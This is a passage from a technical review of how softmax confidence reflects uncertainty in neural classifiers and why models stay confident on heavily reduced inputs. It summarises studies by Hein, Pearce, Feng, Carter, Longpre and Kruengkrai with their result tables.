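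### What softmax leaves out

Softmax compares the known classes only with one another. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox give "cat" a probability of 0.84. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give it the same probability, even if no photograph of an animal ever produces logits that low.

Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, illustrate one consequence with a network that knows only cats and dogs. A photograph of both might score 0.5 for each, which looks like indecision even though the network may have found strong evidence for both. One response is to replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tries this on images of plant disease, on the grounds that competition between classes can inflate confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

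In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) raised a more basic objection that separate outputs would not resolve. They wrote that softmax outputs are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". Training selects one function, but many others would fit the same data about equally well. These functions agree near the training data but can differ widely elsewhere.

Suppose three networks classify the training reviews equally well. On a strange new input, the logit for "positive" is 10 higher than the logit for "negative" in the first network, 1 higher in the second and 7 lower in the third. Their probabilities of "positive" are 0.99995, 0.73 and 0.0009, which average 0.58. Someone who had trained only the first network would see near certainty. Gal and Ghahramani proposed estimating the spread of such predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

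### Confident answers to noise

Researchers had already found inputs on which softmax confidence stays high when it should fall. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of random noise to several classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any digit a probability above 0.5.

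| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with a separate output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax with no hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | none |

Separate outputs reduced the errors, but most remained, so competition between classes explains only part of the problem. The classifier with no hidden layers also failed, so depth isn't the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the errors to linearity, because a linear model's outputs become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. An RBF network behaves differently because each of its units responds only to inputs near a particular point.

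The noise in this experiment was unusually far from any digit. Each pixel value came from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half were negative, which is impossible in an ordinary image.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched within the normal range of pixel values for images that a network would classify with high confidence. They started with random images, altered them at random, and kept any image that raised the network's probability for some class. With a network trained on MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds of this search produced, for every digit, unrecognisable images that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

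A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. A second search method, which generated regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 rounds. People could not have named the objects from these images, but many of the images had a feature of the class the network assigned. The image classified as a baseball, for example, had red stitching on a white background.

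Fooling images show that a network can assign high confidence to meaningless inputs, but not how often this happens, because Nguyen and colleagues selected the images for high confidence.

### Why scaling an input drives confidence towards one

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the point about linearity for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. These units are very common, and most of the ResNets described earlier use them.

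A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero. A network of them therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight line. If x is an image, this makes it brighter. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the scaled input can never leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there.

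From then on, each class's logit is α s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. If class c has the steepest slope, its probability is

p_c = 1 / [1 + Σ_j exp(−α(s_c − s_j) + a_j − a_c)]

where the sum covers all the other classes. Every s_c − s_j is positive, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, and p_c approaches one. Suppose the slopes for cat, dog and fox are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and the constants are all zero. The confidence in "cat" is 0.38 when α is 1, 0.71 when α is 10 and 0.99995 when α is 100.

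The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. This happens in a negligible share of directions, unless the network treats two classes identically throughout a region. Temperature scaling does not prevent the high confidence. With T = 2, every slope halves, and confidence reaches the same 0.99995 at α = 200.

By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that an RBF network's probabilities approach 1/K for each of K classes far from all the training data, so a classifier's confidence can fall as one would hope. However, Goodfellow and colleagues had found deep RBF networks difficult to train.

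The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues still tested the idea on noise images by searching for the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, each network still gave more than 98% of the images a confidence above 95%. But these were still unusual inputs, because noise made 28 times brighter and then cut back is almost entirely white.

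### How far confidence falls on real images

Softmax confidence can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs even when the probabilities are inaccurate. If a network assigns a confidence of 0.95 to familiar images and 0.80 to unfamiliar ones, a threshold between the two will separate them, though 0.80 is far too high for an image that belongs to none of the classes.

The usual measure of this separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If three familiar photographs get confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones get 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50, the familiar photograph has the higher confidence in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 67%.

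Hein and colleagues measured both average confidence and AUROC for normally trained networks:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | New MNIST digits | 0.991 | |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 88.3% |
| MNIST digits | Pictures of clothes | 0.654 | 97.2% |
| MNIST digits | Noise | 0.463 | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits | Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 3.1% |
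| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.800 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise | 0.825 | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 3.5% |

Confidence fell on every unfamiliar dataset that had not been manipulated. The 0.800 confidence on house numbers makes no sense as a probability, since CIFAR-10 has no class for them, but it is low enough to give some warning. With the altered noise, however, the network gave nearly every noise image a higher confidence than nearly every real image.

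Training on counterexamples helped with inputs that resembled them. Hein and colleagues retrained the networks to give every class the same probability on noise, including altered noise. This had little effect on the networks' test error. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs.

### Why there is any signal at all

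In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) quoted researchers who had dismissed softmax confidence, and asked why it should fall on unfamiliar images. If confidence carried no information about epistemic uncertainty, its AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones should be about 50%. In the published results they collected, it ranged from 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the task typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

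Their explanation begins with the last layer. By that point the network has turned the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector h, and it has a weight vector w_k for each class. Leaving out a small constant, the logit for class k is

logit_k = |w_k| × |h| × cos θ_k

where |w_k| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ_k is the angle between them. Confidence therefore depends on how long the feature vector is and where it points.

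Pearce and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors are equally long and spread as evenly as possible, with the training examples of each class in a tight cluster along that class's vector. For three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, although the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together. Even spacing leaves plenty of room between the clusters, and an input that falls there gets low confidence.

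To check that the spacing of the last-layer weight vectors matters, they trained a small network to recognise three digits while holding those vectors fixed in various arrangements. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the network with evenly spaced vectors and one that learned its weights normally separated digits from pictures of clothes well.

Spacing helps only if unfamiliar inputs actually land between the clusters, and here Pearce and colleagues pointed to the earlier layers. A deep network keeps features that distinguish its training classes and filters out most of the rest. A picture of a shoe has few of the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, so its feature vector tends to be short. Any such strokes it does have are likely to occur in a combination that no digit has, which turns the vector away from every cluster. With three evenly spaced weight vectors of length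 1, the effect on confidence looks like this:

| Feature vector | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length 5, pointing at "cat" | 5, −2.5, −2.5 | 0.999 |
| Length 1, pointing at "cat" | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |
| Length 5, midway between "cat" and "dog" | 2.5, 2.5, −5 | 0.50 |

Shortening the feature vector has the same effect as raising the temperature T.

Pearce and colleagues looked for this filtering in a network trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black or white pixels. They fed it more than 100 million random patterns and picked out the ones with the highest confidence for each digit. These patterns were noisy, but they all had features reminiscent of the digit. Nguyen and colleagues' "baseball" fits the same account, since the confidence came from its red stitching, which does distinguish baseballs from other classes.

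Pearce and colleagues argue that textbook pictures of overconfidence are misleading. These pictures usually show a classifier with only two input numbers, whose confidence rises steadily towards the edges of the plot. With two inputs, the network has hardly anything to filter out, and the obvious way to make an unusual input is to enlarge a normal one. Enlarging the input to a ReLU network enlarges its feature vector, which raises its confidence. Hein and colleagues' theorem is correct about this situation, but an unfamiliar photograph is seldom just a much brighter version of a familiar one.

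### Saturation, extrapolation and feature overlap

Pearce and colleagues then measured how much of the remaining failure came from each of three causes.

Softmax confidence saturates when the largest probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Inputs that share this value can't be ranked by confidence. Dividing the logits by 10 before applying softmax restores the ranking.

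Extrapolation occurs when an unfamiliar input lands further out than the training clusters and gets higher confidence than familiar inputs. Pearce and colleagues include the related problem of overlapping training classes under the same heading. When classes overlap, the network should give low confidence to ambiguous familiar inputs, so low confidence no longer distinguishes unfamiliar ones.

Feature overlap is the most serious of the three because it happens before softmax. If a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same feature vector, any measure computed from that vector will be the same for both.

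Pearce and colleagues separated these causes by comparing scores. One score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread and worked slightly better than the largest probability alone. Another was a density estimate, which doesn't use softmax and measures how common similar feature vectors were in the training data. Because the density estimate can flag an input beyond the clusters as unusual, they attributed its advantage over entropy to extrapolation. They attributed what it still missed to feature overlap.

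For the first test they trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. The first three columns of figures are AUROC, and the last two are percentage points of AUROC lost:

| Trained on | Largest probability | Entropy | Density estimate | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
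| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The original table gives 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, which appears to be a misprint for 10.7. The density estimate's 89.3% is 10.7 points short of 100%, and the table's average of 7.4 is correct only if 10.7 is used.

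In this test, entropy fell short of a perfect score by 11.6 points on average. Extrapolation accounted for 36% of that shortfall, feature overlap for 64%, and saturation for none. Pearce and colleagues noted that this contradicts the common view that extrapolation is the main problem. However, extrapolation caused most of the shortfall on the two simple greyscale datasets, while feature overlap caused most of it on the three sets of colour photographs. The method also counts every failure of the density estimate as overlap, so a better estimate might have reduced overlap's share.

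Pretraining nearly removed all three problems. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained EfficientNet on satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers or bean leaves, again using the other four as unfamiliar data. The average AUROC was 99.0% for the largest probability and 100.0% for the density estimate. A pretrained network has learned a wider range of features, so different images are less likely to produce the same feature vector. The test was also fairly easy, because the datasets look very different from one another.

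Pearce and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only unfamiliar data from unrelated datasets, with training data that contained few ambiguous examples. They made no claims about calibration or about inputs designed to fool the network. They also discussed an experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, published around the same time, in which the training data included many digits that could be read in more than one way. In that experiment, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 84.0% for detecting pictures of clothes, compared with 97.7% for an ensemble.

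### Is it still a competitive baseline?

Softmax confidence remains hard to beat at finding a classifier's mistakes on familiar classes. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared it with 18 existing alternatives on ImageNet classifiers. The test images were corrupted photographs, artistic renditions, and natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. They measured AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one. For the three networks they report in most detail, softmax confidence scored 85.4%, 85.3% and 83.2%, and no alternative beat it by more than 0.02 points.

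Some of the alternatives did far worse. The largest logit, without softmax, scored 80.2% on the first network, and a nearest-neighbour distance designed for spotting unfamiliar inputs scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

Shin and Kim also show that softmax confidence barely responds to small changes in a network's features in most directions. Their first network, a Vision Transformer, has a feature vector of 768 numbers. At any input, confidence changes fastest in one direction, and a small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves confidence almost unchanged. They tried to recover some of the missing information by adding a measure of how typical an input is of its predicted class. This raised AUROC from 83.2% to 84.1% on the network with the weakest softmax confidence, but by less than 0.1 percentage points on the Vision Transformer.

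Another approach is to make small changes to an image and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried slight rotation, blur, noise and three other changes, and recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On clean images, the combined score was worse than plain softmax confidence at finding errors in every family of models. In one group, it was 5.7 points worse and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

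Kalita and Singh explain the result by proving that a change can flip a prediction only if the gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times the size of the shift it causes in the logits. Softmax confidence is already low when that gap is small. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of only 51.5%.

Softmax confidence was much worse than the consistency score at detecting images altered to mislead the network. Kalita and Singh tested both on an attack that changes each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. The consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 83%. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 37%, which means that attacked images usually got higher confidence than clean ones.

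Softmax confidence has a weaker record on unfamiliar inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which the largest logit consistently outperformed it on large, difficult datasets, probably because the logit keeps the overall level that softmax discards, such as the difference between 4 and −6 for "cat". *VOLTA* also reports that many detectors that beat softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs are worse at finding errors on familiar ones. Shin and Kim's result for the largest logit fits this pattern. Logits' advantage may also depend on the amount of training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), logit scores were only slightly better than softmax scores.

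Good results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to specialised uses. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that many kinds of detectors, including softmax confidence, perform worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores of this kind will not solve the problem. A detector based on uncertainty flags inputs that are hard to classify, whether or not they are new. For example, a network not trained on wolves may confidently label a photograph of a wolf as a dog because the two look alike. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs did not fix this mismatch.

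Softmax confidence therefore carries some signal about unfamiliar inputs. An AUROC of 88% is far above chance, and Pearce and colleagues have a plausible explanation for it. But the signal is not dependable. At 88%, the unfamiliar image still gets the higher confidence in about 12 of every 100 pairs, and a deliberate search can easily find nonsense inputs that get high confidence. Detection only needs confidence to put inputs in the right order, while leave-one-out importance also depends on how much confidence changes.

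## Why do models stay confident when most of the input has been removed?

Neural models often keep their prediction, and most of their confidence in it, when only one or two words of the input remain. The first explanation was that models are overconfident because ordinary training never teaches them to be unsure about fragments. Later work found the same behaviour in well-calibrated models, along with evidence that the fragments contain patterns that predict the label. Both explanations appear partly right, and they lead to different interpretations of a low importance score.

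### Deleting words and leaving them out

Leave-one-out importance tests each word separately and puts it back before testing the next. Feng and colleagues asked what a model does when the deleted words stay deleted. Their method, input reduction, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction.
2. Score the importance of each remaining word.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
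4. If the prediction is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

If importance scores measure how much the prediction depends on each word, the words left after reduction should be the ones the prediction depends on. For example, reducing the invented review "Thin plot but superb acting" should leave "superb". The procedure does not use the correct label. It keeps the prediction unchanged, so the model is equally accurate on the reduced and full inputs.

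Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end when a different choice earlier on would have allowed a shorter result. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several sequences of deletions at once. With L words left, it considers deleting any of the k least important, where

k = max(1, min(5, L − 3))

A ten-word question has five candidates for deletion, a six-word question has three, and a question of four words or fewer has one. Words were scored with the gradient method, which gave the same deletions as running the model once for every word.

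### What was left

Feng and colleagues chose tasks that pair a short text with another input, and deleted words only from the short text. In SQuAD, a reading test, the model marks the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. The models, all from 2017, were DrQA for SQuAD, BiMPM for SNLI, and Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer for VQA.

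The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one example, DrQA correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the fragments still made sense to people, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a second experiment, workers saw the original alongside two shortened versions, one produced by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

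| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the others are percentages correct. The models would have scored 100% on all of these examples, full or reduced. On most tasks, people did much worse with the reduced examples and could barely tell them from examples with words deleted at random.

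Feng and colleagues concluded that the fragments lack the information to support any label. That is a little too strong, since people still recognised 61% of the contradictions, whereas guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The small drop for neutral pairs is less surprising, because "neutral" is a natural answer when a sentence has almost nothing in it.

### The missing Broncos

One SQuAD paragraph says that, to prepare for the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA gives one probability to the first word of its answer and another to the last. Feng and colleagues recorded both at every step of a reduction, and the model answered "Stanford University" each time.

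| Question | First word | Last word | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
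| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because the paragraph names a practice ground for each team and a reader can't know which team the question is about. The model's confidence in the full answer, the product of the two probabilities, rises from 0.80 to 0.81. It stays above 0.79 until "Where" is deleted, then falls to 0.20.

Leave-one-out handles the first deletion well. It gives "Broncos" a score of about −0.01, so a heatmap of the question leaves the team's name unmarked, showing that the model would have answered the same way without it. Feng and colleagues regard this insensitivity to the name as a failure of the model that the explanation method correctly reveals.

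However, leave-one-out never tests a question with two words missing. Suppose deleting "Broncos" from the full question had sharply lowered the model's confidence, but deleting it after "for the Super Bowl" was gone had made no difference. The heatmap would highlight the team's name and look sensible, but it would not show that the model could be just as confident without the name after a few other harmless-looking deletions.

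### Importance scores that shift

Deleting an unimportant word can also change how the remaining words rank. In another SQuAD example, the question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the first deletion, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score. After one more deletion, it had the lowest, and input reduction removed it next.

Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. An importance score measures first-order sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. Second-order sensitivity is how much the importance scores change. A word can have almost no effect on the prediction and still have a large effect on the importance scores.

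A word's importance can reasonably change when other words are removed. In the earlier example of a review with two words of praise, deleting one raises the other's leave-one-out score from 0.10 to 0.30, because the deleted word can no longer make up for the other's removal. If two words matter only as a pair, deleting one instead makes the other useless. A heatmap doesn't show this dependence between words. It gives each word a fixed contribution, as in a weighted sum, but few models work that way.

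### Teaching a model to doubt fragments

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour by fine-tuning each model on its own fragments. They ran input reduction on the whole training set and then adjusted the model to maximise

Σ ln f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers ordinary examples x and rewards high probability on the correct label. The second covers the reduced examples x̃ and rewards high entropy H, meaning evenly spread probabilities. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

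| Measure | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full inputs, original model | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Accuracy on full inputs, fine-tuned model | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Average words left, original model | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Average words left, fine-tuned model | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, and the fragments grew longer. The question about Tesla, which had previously shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" with a confidence of 0.52. People's scores on the fragments rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. On SNLI, their scores rose by only 3 to 5 points for entailment and contradiction, and fell by 2 for neutral pairs. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not help, so the choice of fragments mattered.

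This remedy fits the overconfidence explanation, but another of their results does not fit its usual form. Guo and colleagues observed that confidence tends to outgrow accuracy late in training, so inputs should be harder to reduce for a model from an early stage of training. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on DrQA after every pass through the training data and got similar results each time. They concluded that the training objective itself needed to change.

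### Fifty pixels

The same effect occurs with images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets, the smallest sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a chosen threshold when every other pixel is set to the average value. Much as in input reduction, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered confidence least. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, less than 5% of an image, or at most about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, was enough on average for a confidence of 0.99.

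They then kept only the last 5% of pixels remaining in this search for each image. The networks were slightly more confident on these scattered pixels than on the full photographs, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who tried to classify such images got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown whole photographs.

High confidence on the chosen pixels isn't surprising in itself, because the search selects for it. To find out whether the pixels carry real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on nothing else:

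| Test accuracy | ResNet, 20 layers | ResNet, 18 layers | VGG, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Trained on full images, tested on chosen 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Trained and tested on chosen 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

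Networks trained on the pixel subsets were nearly as accurate as those trained on whole images. Carter and colleagues took this as proof that the subsets are valid statistical patterns in the dataset, and that the models' confidence on them is more than a calibration error.

The test has a weakness because the first network chose the pixels to support its own prediction. That prediction was usually correct, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal the label to a new network. Random pixels can't leak the label this way, and a network trained on them still reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing. Even scattered pixels therefore carry a good deal of information, though far less than one would infer from the 92%.

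The confidence was also specific to each network. One 18-layer ResNet classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Text fragments seem to transfer better. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

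On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach a confidence of 0.9, and many of those pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. Bamboo is a useful clue in a collection where most pictures of bamboo also contain pandas, but it could mislead the network elsewhere.

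Carter and colleagues found that networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on CIFAR-10 images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images to begin with. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed, probably because the pixels then had to include the different patterns that the networks relied on.

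### Better models, equally short fragments

If poor calibration were the main cause, better-calibrated models should need longer fragments. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) tested this with BERT and XLNet, two language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Other researchers had found such models better calibrated than older ones and better at spotting unusual inputs. The fragments still averaged 1 to 3 tokens on six question-answering datasets, where full questions averaged 8 to 19. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases.

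The most common SQuAD fragment, 40% of the total, was an empty question, and the model still chose the same answer from the paragraph alone. A paragraph may contain one detail that people are especially likely to ask about, and a model that has learned to find such details can answer without the question.

Longpre and colleagues also checked whether the fragments reflect the quirks of one dataset. They gave fragments produced by a model trained on one dataset to a model trained on another. The second model did much better on them than on random fragments of the same length, closing 46.6% of the gap between its scores on random fragments and on full questions. Some of the information in the fragments is therefore useful beyond the dataset they came from.

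Penalising models' confidence on fragments, as Feng and colleagues had done, made the fragments easier for people to use. With BERT's fragments, people answered 43.5% of questions exactly right, up from 32.0%. But the models' F1 scores on other datasets fell by 2.7 points on average, with large differences between datasets.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, measured calibration and fragment length in the same models. Using three datasets, they trained RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, to judge claims against a piece of evidence, then deleted tokens from the claim and left the evidence unchanged. FEVER has three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), while VitaminC and COVIDFACT have only the first two.

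They compared three kinds of training, using the confidence penalty that Feng and colleagues had adapted. It rewards entropy, and they applied it either to full claims or to reduced ones. Each cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and then the average number of tokens in the reduced claims:

| Training | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.2%, 5.8 tokens | 2.4%, 4.1 tokens | 4.0%, 2.4 tokens |
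| Penalty on full claims | 7.3%, 4.7 tokens | 1.5%, 3.7 tokens | 2.6%, 2.3 tokens |
| Penalty on reduced claims | 13.5%, 6.2 tokens | 2.1%, 6.8 tokens | 4.1%, 4.2 tokens |

The penalty on full claims improved calibration on all three datasets, but the fragments became slightly shorter. On FEVER and VitaminC, the models were even a little underconfident in the confidence range from 0.95 to 1, where most of their predictions fell. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi concluded that overconfidence can't be the only cause.

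The penalty on reduced claims lengthened the fragments but lost most or all of the improvement in calibration. Still, it did little harm compared with no penalty, and it slightly lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on COVIDFACT.

Longer fragments were not always more meaningful either. Each refuted claim in COVIDFACT is a true claim with one important word replaced, so a program can check whether the fragment still contains the replacement. Among correct predictions, it did 49.5% of the time with no penalty and 60.1% of the time with the penalty on reduced claims. Another version of the penalty produced the longest fragments on this dataset, at 7.2 tokens, but they contained the replacement only 36.5% of the time.

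### Overconfidence or a shortcut?

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset without being a good reason for it. The lengths of the reduced claims suggest that the model relies on shortcuts. On COVIDFACT, supported claims shrank from 19.7 tokens to 11.9 on average, but refuted claims shrank from 20.5 to 3.1. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi suggest that when people or programs turn true claims into false ones, they leave traces that a model can learn. Another possible explanation is that the model needs evidence to answer "supported" and outputs "refuted" for anything else. Deleting words from a refuted claim would then rarely change the answer.

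They repeated the test that Carter and colleagues had run on images, training new models on the fragments with the true labels attached. They also made random claims, each with as many randomly chosen tokens as the reduced claim. These are the results with no penalty, giving accuracy and then ECE:

| Trained on | Tested on | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full claims | Full claims | 82.7%, 15.2% | 96.2%, 2.4% | 94.2%, 4.0% |
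| Full claims | Reduced claims | 82.7%, 10.5% | 96.2%, 6.3% | 94.1%, 8.4% |
| Full claims | Random claims | 56.9%, 34.5% | 64.3%, 27.8% | 62.4%, 23.4% |
| Reduced claims | Reduced claims | 81.4%, 17.9% | 94.1%, 3.3% | 90.7%, 6.3% |
| Random claims | Random claims | 74.8%, 23.0% | 79.4%, 12.5% | 72.2%, 7.7% |

Models trained only on reduced claims lost 1 to 4 points of accuracy. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi therefore argue that the fragments contain real patterns, even though people can't make sense of them. As with the pixels, some of this accuracy may come from how the fragments were selected. On COVIDFACT, a fragment's length alone is a strong clue to the label, because refuted claims are reduced to much shorter fragments. The random claims have the same lengths, so they contain the same clue.

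The table's results for models trained on full claims and tested on random ones also support the overconfidence explanation. On FEVER, such a model had an ECE of 2.4% on full claims and 27.8% on random claims, where its accuracy was 64.3%, so its confidence must have stayed far too high. Good calibration on full claims therefore does not rule out overconfidence on fragments as a cause.

The model looks much better on the reduced claims because input reduction keeps a fragment only if the prediction stays the same, so the 96.2% accuracy carries over automatically. Because only 3.8% of these predictions are wrong, overconfidence can contribute at most 3.8 points to the 6.3% ECE, and at least 2.5 points must come from underconfidence. But the fragment "is associated" could come from a true claim or a false one. The right confidence for it depends on all the claims that might have produced it,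 and input reduction includes only those for which the model's answer stayed the same.

A low importance score means different things under the two explanations. If the model relies on a shortcut, the low score for "Broncos" is accurate because the model found its answer some other way, and better calibration shouldn't change the score. If the model is overconfident, the score is low because confidence didn't drop when a word the model uses was removed, and a better measure of uncertainty might raise it.

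Deleting a word cannot show whether the model ignores it or uses it in a way the leave-one-out score fails to reflect, but replacing the word could. If a researcher changes "Broncos" to "Panthers" and the model still answers "Stanford University", it is not using the team name. If the answer changes to San Jose State, the model does use the name, and the leave-one-out score failed to reflect this.

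### Shortened prompts for large language models

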